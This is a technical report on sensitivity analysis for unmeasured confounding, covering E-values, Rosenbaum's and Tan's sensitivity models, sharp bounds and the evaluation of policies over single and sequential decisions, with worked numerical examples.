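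The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding named in 2017, is the value that R_A and R_Y must both reach to explain away the whole association, if they are equal. Setting B equal to the observed ratio and solving the quadratic gives

E = RR + √(RR (RR − 1)).

A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.41, and the ninefold ratio for smoking has an E-value of about 17.5 (own arithmetic). If either R_A or R_Y is below the E-value, the other must be above it.

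The "without assumptions" in the title applies only to statements about the minimum strength hidden context would need to explain the result away. Ding and VanderWeele point out that claiming the hidden context is no stronger than some value is an assumption.

E-values are popular partly because they are easy to compute, which has also drawn criticism. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues correctly objected in 2019 that an E-value is only the risk ratio on a different scale, so it adds no information, and that no general cut-off separates safe values from unsafe ones. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) give an example of the cut-off problem in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. One research team had called its findings on back pain "moderately robust" with E-values between 1.32 and 1.92. Xiang and colleagues asked four language models whether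 hidden confounding could explain away the weakest of these findings. One model rated this as highly likely, and the other three rated it as possible.

The E-value also depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. In the example with 80% and 60% success, the ratio for success is 1.33 and its E-value is 2. In the same records, the failure rates are 20% and 40%, so the ratio for failure is 2 and its E-value is 3.41. If a paper reports only the odds ratio, which is 2.67 here, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking its square root when the outcome is common, which gives a third E-value of 2.65 (own arithmetic). None of these is wrong, since R_A and R_Y mean something different for failures than for successes, but a reader who sees only one of them could easily be misled.

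VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, responded with three rules. Researchers should give the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate, name specific confounders that might be missing, and compare the E-value with associations measured in their own or earlier work. In Ding and VanderWeele's example, the E-value is 3.62 for the estimate and 2.15 for the confidence interval (own arithmetic). These rules answer most of the criticism because they require researchers to consider particular confounders, but the criticism is fair when a paper reports the E-value alone.

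The E-value measures how hard it would be to explain a difference away, but someone choosing a policy also needs to know how well each action would do.

### What the records allow without assumptions

In the example, half of the cases got action 1, and 80% of those succeeded. Nobody knows how the other half would have done with action 1. If all of them would have failed, the overall success rate of action 1 is 0.5 × 80% = 40%. If all of them would have succeeded, it is 90%. For action 0, the overall success rate is between 30% and 80%.

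The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They require only that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats them as the simplest sensitivity analysis and the starting point for adding limits on the hidden influence.

Bounds that make no assumptions rarely show which action is better. In this example, the advantage of action 1 over action 0 lies between −40 and +60 percentage points. With two actions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the range is always exactly 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, however many records there are. Any firmer conclusion requires an assumption about how the person chose.

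### Two ways to limit the hidden influence

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed such an assumption in 1987, for studies that compare matched pairs of people. Take two cases that look alike in the record but differ in hidden context, u and u′. As Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, state it, Rosenbaum's condition is

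1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | x, u) / odds(A = 1 | x, u′) ≤ Γ,

where the odds are the probability of choosing the action divided by the probability of not choosing it.

Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, compares each case with the average instead:

1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | x, u) / odds(A = 1 | x) ≤ Γ.

The denominator now contains only quantities the analyst can estimate from the log. In both models, Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Neither model limits how strongly hidden context affects the outcome, whereas the E-value depends on how strongly it affects both the decision and the outcome.

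Tan's model permits more confounding for the same Γ. If no two cases differ by more than a factor of Γ, no case differs from the average by more than that factor. But two cases on opposite sides of the average, each within a factor of Γ of it, can differ from each other by a factor of up to Γ².

An example in which the action makes no difference shows how the measures relate. Out of every 100 cases, 70 succeed and 30 fail whatever the person does, and the person has some idea which will succeed (own example).

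| | Person chose action 1 | Person chose action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed either way | 40 | 30 |
| Would fail either way | 10 | 20 |

In this world's log, action 1 succeeded in 40 of 50 cases and action 0 in 30 of 50, the same 80% and 60% as before. The odds of action 1 are 1 on average, 40/30 = 1.33 for the cases that would succeed, and 10/20 = 0.5 for those that would fail. These odds differ from the average by at most a factor of 2, so Tan's Γ is 2. The odds for the two kinds of case differ from each other by a factor of 1.33/0.5 = 2.67, which is Rosenbaum's Γ.

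A reader who sees "the result holds up to Γ = 2" therefore has to check which model Γ comes from. From here on, Γ is the parameter in Tan's model unless Rosenbaum is named, because most work on policies uses Tan's model.

### From odds to weights

Let π be the average probability of the action among cases with the same recorded context, and π_u the probability once hidden context u is known. If the hidden context made the action half as likely as average, each such case in the log has to stand for twice as many cases in the population. Its weight is therefore w = π / π_u, and the average outcome if everyone got action a is the weighted average

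E[Y(a)] = E[w Y | A = a].

The analyst doesn't know π_u, but Tan's model limits it. The odds against the action, (1 − π_u)/π_u, lie between (1 − π)/(πΓ) and Γ(1 − π)/π. Since 1/π_u = 1 + (1 − π_u)/π_u, multiplying through by π gives

π + (1 − π)/Γ ≤ w ≤ π + Γ(1 − π).

*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) uses the same limits. In the example, where π = 0.5 and Γ = 2, each weight lies between 0.75 and 1.5.

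One might now give every success with action 1 the lowest weight and every failure the highest. The weighted average would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. But the weights would then average 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9, and no real population can produce that. True weights always average 1 among the cases with the action:

E[w | A = a] = Σ P(u | A = a) · π/π_u = Σ P(u) = 1,

because by Bayes' rule P(u | A = a) = P(u) π_u / π. Reweighting changes how many cases of each hidden kind there are, but the kinds must still add up to the whole population.

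With this constraint, action 1 succeeds for between 70% and 85% of the population. The 20% of failures make up at most 30% of the population if they have the highest weight, 1.5, and at least 15% if they have the lowest, 0.75. The range for action 0 is 45% to 70%. The upper end comes from giving failures the lowest weight (0.4 × 0.75 = 30% fail), and the lower end from giving successes the lowest weight (0.6 × 0.75 = 45% succeed).

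| Γ | Success with action 1 | Success with action 0 | Advantage of action 1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 1.5 | 75 to 83.3% | 50 to 66.7% | 8.3 to 33.3 |
| 2 | 70 to 85% | 45 to 70% | 0 to 40 |
| 4 | 50 to 87.5% | 37.5 to 75% | −25 to 50 |
| No limit | 40 to 90% | 30 to 80% | −40 to 60 |

The tipping point is 2, where the worst case for action 1 equals the best case for action 0. Below 2, action 1 is better in every world that fits the records and the assumption. At 2, action 1 may have no advantage, as in the world where 70 of 100 cases succeed whatever the person does.

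These bounds are sharp. In *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, Dorn and Guo (2021) prove that any weights that stay within the limits and average 1 for each recorded context correspond to some possible world with exactly the same log. Every value in the range could therefore be true, so no analysis of the same records can narrow the range without a further assumption.

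Leaving out the constraint can change the conclusion. An older method, which Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya published in 2019, lets each weight vary freely within its limits and then divides by the sum of the weights. In the example at Γ = 2, it gives 66.7 to 88.9% for action 1 and 42.9 to 75% for action 0. These ranges overlap, and the apparent tipping point drops from 2 to 1.63 (own arithmetic), so an analyst would report that the finding was more fragile than it is.

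The older method loses more precision when the recorded context predicts the outcome well, because it can put heavy weights on all the patients who were healthy to begin with, even though the log shows how many there were. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, the sharp range at Γ = 2 is about ±0.27. The older method's range is at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the spread of a recorded variable that helps determine the outcome, so it is more than three times as wide when σ is 3.

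### Can both worst cases hold at once?

The range for action 1's advantage in the table comes from subtracting the best case for one action from the worst case for the other. This is always safe, but it could be too pessimistic if no single world contained both extremes. Dorn and Guo prove that under Tan's model some world always contains both, so an analyst can bound each action separately, subtract, and still get a sharp result.

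Rosenbaum's model doesn't generally have this property. At a Rosenbaum Γ of 2, the example gives success rates of 73.3 to 84.4% for action 1 and 51.4 to 67.5% for action 0, so action 1's advantage is at least 5.8 points. But action 1's rate can be as low as 73.3% only if the person favoured action 1, as strongly as the limit allows, in exactly the cases where it would succeed. Action 0's rate can be as high as 67.5% only if the person favoured action 1 just as strongly in exactly the cases where action 0 would succeed. Both can hold only if the two sets of cases are the same, which is impossible because one is 73.3% of the population and the other is 67.5% (own argument). The true minimum is therefore above 5.8 points. Yadlowsky and colleagues prove that subtracting the separate bounds gives a sharp bound in their model if the two potential outcomes have mirror-image distributions, and leave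 the general case open.

### Estimating the bounds with many recorded variables

The example has no recorded context, but a hospital log might have dozens of variables. Few patients will match on all of them, so the analyst has to estimate the worst case with a statistical model.

Yadlowsky and colleagues do this for Rosenbaum's Γ. In a recorded situation x, the lower bound for action 1 is

π(x) μ(x) + (1 − π(x)) θ(x),

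where π(x) is the probability of action 1, μ(x) is the average recorded outcome with action 1, and θ(x) is the worst possible average for the cases that got action 0 instead. Only θ is unusual. Under Rosenbaum's model, an outcome can be at most Γ times as over-represented among those other cases as any other outcome is. In the worst case, outcomes below θ count Γ times as much as outcomes above it. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that θ is then the prediction that minimises a lopsided squared error:

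average of (Y − θ)² when Y is above θ, and of Γ(Y − θ)² when Y is below it.

In the example with Γ = 2, this gives 0.8(1 − θ) = 2 × 0.2 × θ, so θ = 0.667. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 73.3%, as before. Most machine-learning methods can handle the task because it is now ordinary prediction with a modified penalty.

A bound computed directly from flexible models would be unreliable because those models make errors. The procedure therefore splits the data into several parts. For each part, it fits π, θ and a scaling term on the rest of the data, then computes the bound on the held-out part, with a correction based on the remaining prediction errors. With this correction, the errors of the fitted models multiply one another instead of adding up, so moderately accurate models are enough for valid confidence intervals. At Γ = 1, the method reduces to a standard estimator that tolerates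 one badly wrong model if the other is right, but above 1 it loses that protection if θ is wrong.

In simulations with a true effect of 1 and a Rosenbaum Γ of 2.72, increasing the number of records from 100 to 1,600 cut the standard error of the lower bound from 0.24 to 0.06, but narrowed the gap between the lower and upper bounds only from 0.84 to 0.78. With eight recorded variables and 1,100 records, the estimated range was 1.00 to 1.78, compared with 0.87 to 2.13 for a method that matches similar cases in pairs.

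In Tan's model, the weights must average 1 in every recorded situation, which creates an enormous number of constraints. Dorn and Guo found a shortcut based on the form of the worst case, in which outcomes below a cut-off get the highest weight and all others get the lowest. If a share q of outcomes lies above the cut-off, an average weight of 1 requires q/Γ + (1 − q)Γ = 1, so q = Γ/(Γ + 1) (own derivation). At Γ = 2, the highest weight goes to the worst third of outcomes in the worst case and to the best third in the best case. For each bound, the analyst only has to estimate one quantile in each situation and add a single constraint that involves it.

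At least in large samples, a poor estimate of the quantile makes the bounds too wide rather than too narrow. With 500 records, however, one version of the method produced intervals that contained the whole range 85% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

Dorn and Guo also derive a formula that shows what kind of data would narrow the range. If outcomes follow a bell curve around their predicted value, with standard deviation s, the range for the effect at Γ = 2 extends about 0.55 s on either side of the estimate (this report's calculation from their formula). Recording variables that improve the prediction of the outcome reduces s and narrows the range, even if those variables were unrelated to the person's choice.

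### Choosing an action when the ranges overlap

Above the tipping point, no action is certain to be best, so choosing one requires a decision rule. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2025) describes three. An optimist picks the action with the highest upper bound, and a pessimist picks the one with the highest lower bound. The third rule, minimax regret, is to pick the action whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest.

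In the example, all three rules choose action 1 at every value of Γ, even with no limit on the hidden influence, when action 1 is no longer guaranteed to be best.

The rules give different answers when the log contains few cases of one action. Suppose the person chose action 1 in only 10% of cases, and the success rates were still 80% for action 1 and 60% for action 0. Without assumptions, action 1 succeeds between 8% and 98% of the time, and action 0 between 54% and 64%. The optimist still chooses action 1. The pessimist chooses action 0, as does someone minimizing maximum regret, because the largest possible loss is 44 percentage points with action 0 and 56 with action 1 (own arithmetic). Pessimism therefore favours actions that people already take often, which suits a hospital better than a website testing layouts.

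### Learning a policy against the worst case

Most policies choose different actions in different situations. The worst-case value of a new policy π_new is the average, over all recorded situations, of

Σ π_new(a | x) · L(a, x),

where L(a, x) is the sharp lower bound for action a in situation x. The pessimist's policy maximises this average.

In 2018, Kallus and Zhou trained such policies with two optimisers, one searching for the most damaging weights while the other improved the policy. Their bounds were not sharp, and the search could be unstable. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search for weights with Dorn and Guo's formula. The method uses one part of the data to fit the probability of each action, the quantile, and the average outcomes above and below it. On the other part, it computes the worst-case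 value, corrects it for errors in the fitted models, and adjusts the policy step by step to raise the corrected value. In large samples, the corrected estimate has the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can have.

They prove that, with high probability, a policy's true value is no worse than its estimated bound, apart from a margin that shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, and a policy with a weaker guarantee than the chosen one might still do better in reality.

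Hess and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with two actions, one recorded variable and a hidden coin flip. The table shows how much better each method's policy did than choosing at random, averaged over ten runs. Both robust methods received the true Γ.

| True Γ | Standard reweighting | Standard doubly robust method | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
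| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

At Γ = 2, the standard methods, which ignore confounding, did slightly better than the new method, which guards against it. The new method did better at Γ = 4, and at Γ = 8 the standard methods were barely better than chance. Nobody knows the true Γ in practice, but the new method tolerated error in the setting. When the true value was 7, it still beat the standard doubly robust method with Γ set as high as 100.

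A second test used a randomised trial of aspirin, heparin, both or neither for stroke patients. To create confounding, Hess and colleagues deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed the blood pressure column. The original randomisation let them estimate how well each learned policy would do. Their method produced the best policy of those compared, but only with Γ set to 24, and the method did badly when Γ was very small.

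This result is strange because the deletions were much milder than a Γ of 24 implies. If the four treatment groups were equally large, blood pressure changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of at most about 3 (own arithmetic), so the correct Γ would have been about 3 or less. The policy may have done well at 24 because extreme caution suits this dataset, or because of errors in the fitted models. The trial is evidence that a policy trained against the worst case can do well on real patients, but it provides little evidence that the best-performing Γ measures the amount of confounding.

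Hess and colleagues also bound how much a new policy improves on an existing one, by comparing the worst case for the new policy with the best case for the old. This comparison is needlessly strict when the policies mostly agree. In the 80% and 60% example at Γ = 2, it would allow "always action 1" to be 15 points worse than itself (own arithmetic). Whatever the hidden context, two policies' outcomes can differ only in situations where the policies choose differently. An analyst who wants to change a few decisions in a hospital's routine should bound the difference only in those situations, which may give a useful guarantee even when the bounds on each policy's overall value are too wide to help.

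## Bounding the value of a policy over many decisions

A course of treatment or a car journey involves many decisions, and a person's private knowledge may influence all of them. A limit on hidden confounding that seems modest for one decision can then allow a very large error over the whole sequence.

### How the error multiplies

Importance sampling extends the reweighting estimate from single decisions to sequences. Let H_t be everything on record up to decision t, A_t the action the person took there, and Y the outcome of the whole sequence, or episode. The estimated value of a new policy π is

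E[Y · ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T], where ρ_t = π(A_t | H_t) / π_b(A_t | H_t).

Suppose the new policy always acts, and the person acted with probability 1/2 at the first decision and 1/4 at the second. Each record in which the person acted both times counts 2 × 4 = 8 times, and all other records count 0 times.

If the person also used hidden context u, the correct denominator is π_b(A_t | H_t, u), so every factor in the product may be wrong. With an even chance of acting and Γ = 2, the correct factor is between 0.75 and 1.5 times the estimated one. After ten such decisions, a record's correct weight could be anywhere from 0.06 to 58 times its estimated weight (own arithmetic). Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bounds that multiply in this way may be too conservative to be useful. Requiring the weights to average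 1 narrowed the range a good deal for a single decision, but over a sequence it leads to a nonconvex optimisation problem, in which a search can settle on an answer that isn't the true extreme.

The danger exists even when the actions have no effect. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) show this with a small example in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*. Each episode starts with one flip of a fair coin, and it succeeds on heads and fails on tails, whatever anyone does. The person sees the coin and is somewhat more likely to act when it shows heads. With a Γ of 2 in Rosenbaum's sense, which compares two hidden values with each other, the person acts at each decision with probability 59% after heads and 41% after tails.

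Always acting and never acting both succeed half the time. But an episode with ten actions in a row is 2^5 = 32 times as likely after heads as after tails, so 32 out of 33 such episodes succeed. The table shows what an analyst with unlimited data would estimate, which I calculated from their set-up.

| Decisions per episode | Apparent success of always acting | Apparent success of never acting |
|---|---|---|
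| 1 | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A much weaker influence has the same effect if the episode is long enough. With a Γ of 1.1 and 50 decisions, always acting appears to succeed 92% of the time.

To correct the ten-decision estimate, the analyst would have to count each failure 32 times as heavily as each success, but there may be no failures to count. In a log of 10,000 episodes, the person acts at all ten decisions in only about 25, and on average fewer than one of those fails (own arithmetic). A longer sequence of decisions therefore increases the bias and leaves fewer records with which to detect it.

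### Confounding at one known decision

Namkoong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that hidden context affected only one decision and that the analyst knows which one. For example, a doctor may decide whether to give antibiotics at admission partly because of an illness that nobody recorded, and the care team may then follow a standard protocol based on recorded measurements. A bank employee may use judgement to screen a new client for fraud before software makes the later decisions. In other cases, the hidden fact may enter the record before the next decision.

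With one confounded decision, a crude lower bound divides every positive outcome by Γ and multiplies every negative outcome by Γ. This discards a lot of information. In the earlier single-decision example, where action 1 succeeded in 80% of recorded cases, the crude bound at Γ = 2 is 40%, which already follows from the records without any assumption about Γ. The sharp bound under Rosenbaum's model at the same Γ is 73.3% (own arithmetic).

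Namkoong and colleagues' better bound turns the search for the worst case into a prediction problem. Call the confounded decision t*.

1. Multiply each outcome by the weights for the later decisions, Z = Y · ρ_(t*+1) · … · ρ_T. The average of Z is then the average outcome if the new policy takes over after t*.
2. For each action a and history h, estimate κ(h, a), a lower limit on the average of Z for the cases in which the person did something other than a. κ minimises the same lopsided squared error as in Yadlowsky and colleagues' single-decision method, with Z in place of the outcome.
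3. Combine the recorded cases with the worst case for the others: π_b(a | h) · E[Z | h, a] + (1 − π_b(a | h)) · κ(h, a).
4. Average the result over actions, using the new policy's probabilities, and over histories, using the weights for the decisions before t*.

The procedure needs only one prediction model for each action available at t*. With eight possible actions at each of five decisions, and the first decision confounded, it needs 8 models, whereas a method that bounded each sequence of actions from t* onward separately would need 32,768 (own arithmetic).

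The drawback of this saving is that the bound is loose unless the confounded decision is the last one, as Namkoong and colleagues say in the published version. A likely reason is that the worst case may weight records by chance variation in the later actions, which the hidden context at t* could not have influenced (own explanation).

#### The sepsis and autism simulations

They tested the method in simulations, where they could compute each policy's true value. One simulator models patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It tracks four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes, and doctors can use antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. An episode ends after at most five steps, with a score of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. The policies differ only in whether they give antibiotics at the first step, and otherwise act optimally.

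To add confounding, the researchers made the simulated doctors more likely to give antibiotics to patients whose hidden condition favoured recovery. Later decisions didn't depend on the hidden condition. With a true Γ of 2, ordinary evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. The crude bound could no longer establish any benefit, but the better bound could.

With a true Γ of 5, doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of patients with a favourable hidden condition and 31% of the others (own arithmetic). The better bound had a tipping point of 5.6, against 1.75 for the crude one. Antibiotics were better in this simulator, so the method reached the right conclusion at the true level of confounding, though by a small margin. An analyst with real records would not know that the true value was 5, and would need a reason to rule out values above 5.6.

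The second simulator, based on a randomised trial, represents children with autism who speak very little. One group starts with therapist-led language sessions. After 12 weeks, clinicians can add a speech-generating device, favouring children they expect to benefit. The researchers compared this stepwise approach with using the device from the start. In one version the stepwise approach was worse, but with a true Γ of 2, ordinary evaluation ranked it higher. The bound at Γ = 2 correctly showed that confounding could explain the whole apparent advantage.

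In another version the stepwise approach was better, and the method guaranteed its advantage up to a Γ of 4.2. In a test without confounding, the method's tipping point was 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the crude bound. The confounded log had the higher tipping point because confounding had inflated the apparent advantage, and a larger advantage takes more hidden influence to explain away. A high tipping point is therefore not evidence that a log contains little confounding.

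Both tests had short episodes. Namkoong and colleagues found that beyond about ten steps, too few records resembled the new policy for reliable estimates. This problem, which statisticians call a lack of overlap, arises even without hidden context. If a new policy agrees with the person's recorded choice half the time at each of ten decisions, only about one episode in 1,000 matches it throughout.

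Extending the method to even two to five confounded decisions makes the optimisation nonconvex again, because the unknown weights are multiplied together. The one-decision bound is still useful as a first check. If a conclusion fails when hidden context may affect one decision, it will also fail when hidden context may affect several, but a conclusion that passes the check may still fail in the latter case.

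### Hidden context that changes at every step

In the coin example, the same coin influences all ten decisions. Suppose instead that someone tosses a new coin before each decision, and the outcome is the share of tosses that land heads (own example). The person relies on each toss as much as before. The policy of always acting then appears to succeed 58.6% of the time, whether there is one decision or a hundred, because a streak of actions is no longer evidence about a single coin that determines the outcome. At the correct Γ, which is 1.41 in Tan's model, the sharp range is 50 to 64.6% for any number of decisions.

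Kallus and Zhou use this kind of assumption to bound policies over unlimited horizons. They consider a process that runs forever and evaluate a policy by its average reward per step. Instead of weighting whole sequences, they give each state s one weight w(s), the number of times as often the new policy visits it as the recorded person did. The weights have to balance, because every visit to a state comes from somewhere:

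w(k) p_b(k) = Σ w(j) π(a | j) p_b(j, a, k) g_k(a | j),

with the sum running over all states j and actions a. Here p_b(k) is the recorded frequency of state k, and p_b(j, a, k) is how often the person took action a in state j and arrived in k. The unknown g_k(a | j) is an average of 1 / π_b(a | j, u) over the hidden context. Tan's model limits each g, and the same limits apply at every step, so the uncertainty doesn't multiply with the length of the record.

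The range they define is sharp with unlimited data. A computer can quickly check whether a given set of weights is possible, but finding the set that gives the lowest or highest value is hard, so they use an approximate search for all but the smallest problems. They tested the method on two small problems, a random walk between two states and a 3 × 3 grid with hidden wind. In the random walk, the person took one action with probability 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the hidden context, which corresponds to a Γ of 3 (own arithmetic). At that setting, where the method's assumptions hold, the bounds contained the true value in every version they tried.

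The assumptions require the new policy to change the frequency of each state by a factor that is the same for every hidden context. Kallus and Zhou write that this also allows for a fixed personal trait, such as socio-economic status. Bruns-Smith reads them as requiring the hidden context to be drawn afresh at each step, and for traits that influence what happens next, this stricter reading is right (own argument). Suppose a treatment helps patients with a hidden trait and harms the rest, and doctors mostly treat the patients it helps. A policy that treats everyone makes good health more common among patients with the trait and less common among the others. The factor then depends on the trait, which violates the assumptions.

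#### One step at a time

Bruns-Smith bounds a policy's value over a limited number of decisions by assuming that the hidden context is drawn independently at each step. The context can then affect the future only through the next recorded state, which depends only on the current state and action, as in a standard Markov decision process (MDP). The analyst still doesn't know the true transition probabilities, because the log contains hidden confounding, but can work backwards from the last decision and take the worst case at each step.

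The calculation at each step, called a backup, computes the value of an action from the values of the states it may lead to. Let V(x′) be the worst-case value already found for the next state x′, r the reward, P̂ the recorded transition probabilities and π_b the recorded probability of action a in state x. The worst-case backup is a linear programme:

minimise Σ w(x′) P̂(x′ | x, a) [r(x, a, x′) + V(x′)]

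subject to π_b + (1 − π_b)/Γ ≤ w(x′) ≤ π_b + Γ(1 − π_b) and Σ w(x′) P̂(x′ | x, a) = 1.

The limits and the averaging constraint are the ones for a single decision, but the weights now apply to next states.

Fresh draws slow the growth of uncertainty, but small errors still accumulate in tasks where one bad step can ruin everything after it. Suppose doctors choose a treatment half the time, and 98% of the patients who get it survive to the next step (own example). At Γ = 2, the death rate is 1.5 times as high in the worst case, so 97% survive each step. Over ten steps, the ordinary estimate of survival is 82% and the worst case is 74%. Over 100 steps, they are 13% and 5%.

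Bruns-Smith's other bound uses a robust MDP, which evaluates a policy under the worst transition probabilities in a permitted set. It adds a second limit, Δ, on how far hidden context may change the odds of each next state. This lets an expert use knowledge about how the system works. For example, if hidden context cannot affect the transitions, ordinary estimates are correct even if Γ is large.

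Bruns-Smith tested when the two bounds could guarantee that a new policy beat the existing one, using four small benchmark tasks with about 30,000 recorded steps each. The linear-programme bound stopped guaranteeing an improvement at a Γ of 6 in one task and below 3 in the others. The robust-MDP bound guaranteed an improvement at every setting tested in two of the tasks, up to Γ = 10 and Δ = 10. In a third, setting Δ to 2 was enough to keep the guarantee for every Γ tested.

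Part of this improvement remains even when Δ is too large to limit much. Bruns-Smith attributes this to the linear programme ignoring the constraint that the person's action probabilities must add up to 1 for each hidden value. That can explain a gap when there are more than two actions, but with two, the separate worst cases can occur together, so the linear programme loses nothing in a single step by ignoring the constraint. The robust MDP also assumes that the hidden context is a coin flip with the same probability in every state, and in the two-action tasks this assumption is the more likely source of the improvement (own argument). An analyst who cannot justify that assumption should use the wider bound.

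### The cost of lasting hidden context

Bruns-Smith also compared the robust-MDP bound with Namkoong and colleagues' bound, which allows hidden context to last from one decision to the next. To make the comparison possible, Bruns-Smith confounded only the first decision and gave each method the true strength of confounding under that method's definition. The values of the existing policies are approximate and come from a slightly different set-up.

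| Task | Existing policy | New policy, ignoring confounding | Lower bound, lasting context allowed | Lower bound, fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mountain car | −18.19 | −15.69 | −64.50 | −15.96 |
| Gridworld | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

The new policy is certain to beat the existing one in three of the four tasks if the hidden context is drawn afresh for each decision, but only in the graph task if the context may last from one decision to the next. Bruns-Smith concludes that evaluation is far harder when hidden context lasts, and that this case needs new methods.

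This conclusion is right in direction, but the difference is probably smaller than the table suggests. In the usual version of mountain car, each step costs 1 point, so no policy could score below −20 in 20 steps. A lower bound of −64.5 would then be looser than the bound of −20 known without any data. It reflects a loose bounding method and a shortage of matching records as well as the difficulty of the problem. The methods also define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith set Γ to the same number for both, which favours Namkoong and colleagues' method, that method's bounds improved for the toy problem and the graph but remained unusable for the other two tasks.

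Bruns-Smith removed the end points from two of the tasks and followed them for up to 200 steps. Even with fresh draws, the gap between the ordinary estimate and the lower bound grew with the horizon in every case, most of all at Γ = 10. Kallus and Zhou's bounds for an unlimited horizon behaved similarly but were much looser, possibly because they apply to a long-run average, whereas Bruns-Smith's bounds give later rewards less weight.

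A wide bound is at least safe, but a bound that assumes fresh draws when the context lasts can be narrow and wrong. This happens in the original coin example with ten decisions if the analyst records the earlier actions as part of the state. A step-by-step bound allows for hidden influence on the next state at each decision, but the coin affects nothing recorded before the outcome, so only the last backup makes any correction. At Γ = 2, the resulting "worst case" success rate for always acting is 95.7% (own arithmetic), while the true rate is 50%.

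### Worst-case values with many recorded variables

A hospital record has too many possible states to solve a separate linear programme for each one. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) replace the programmes with prediction models in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*. They again assume that hidden context doesn't carry over from one step to the next.

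Let Y now be the reward at one step plus the worst-case value of the next state. The worst-case backup has a simple form:

α · (average of Y) + (1 − α) · (average of the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) of the values of Y), where α = π_b + (1 − π_b)/Γ.

With Γ = 2 and π_b = 0.5, this is three quarters of the ordinary average plus one quarter of the average of the worst third. In the single-decision example with 80% success, the worst third has a success rate of 40%, so the bound is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, as before (own arithmetic).

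The method starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each step, it does the following:

- compute Y for every record from the model fitted to the next step;
- estimate, for each state and action, the cut-off below which the worst values lie;
- combine the values as in the formula, with a correction that makes small errors in the cut-off nearly harmless;
- fit an ordinary prediction model to the results, which gives the worst-case value of each action.

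To evaluate a given policy, the analyst averages these values over its actions. To learn a new policy, the analyst picks the action with the highest worst-case value. With more than two actions, the bounds remain valid but may be wider than necessary, because the worst cases for different actions may be incompatible.

An analyst can't test Γ from the log but can check one consequence of fresh draws. Given the current state and action, earlier states and actions should not help predict what happens next. Suppose the coin example has two decisions, and the analyst looks only at episodes in which the person acted at the second. If the same toss applies to both decisions, the success rate is 66.7% when the person also acted at the first decision and 50% when they didn't. With a new toss each time, the chance that the second toss landed heads is 58.6% in both cases (own arithmetic).

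The test should use the original state, and if earlier events do help with prediction, that should count against the assumption. Adding the whole history to the state makes the test always pass, since there is nothing earlier left to add, but it does not change how long the hidden context lasts. The false guarantee of 95.7% arose in this way.

### Work on lasting hidden context since 2022

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) studies hidden confounders that are set at the start of each episode and stay fixed, and points out that robust fitted-Q methods don't cover them. In the sepsis simulator, its methods for such confounders clearly outperformed versions of standard methods that ignored confounding.

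Tan (2023) extended the marginal sensitivity model to many periods in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*. The paper derives sharp and more conservative bounds for several versions of the model. These formulas give the bounds that unlimited observed data would yield, and estimating them from a finite sample is a separate problem. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) derives sharp bounds for two time points and notes that practical estimators are difficult to build. It studies policies that shift the odds of treatment by some factor instead of replacing the existing decisions. Such modest changes keep more of the records relevant, which should help with the overlap problem.

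Another approach is to find which decisions are sensitive to hidden confounding. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to treatments that change over time, and calculates how much hidden confounding at each stage would remove the estimated effect. This could help an analyst decide where better records would be most useful, but a separate value for each stage doesn't show the combined effect of moderate confounding at every stage.

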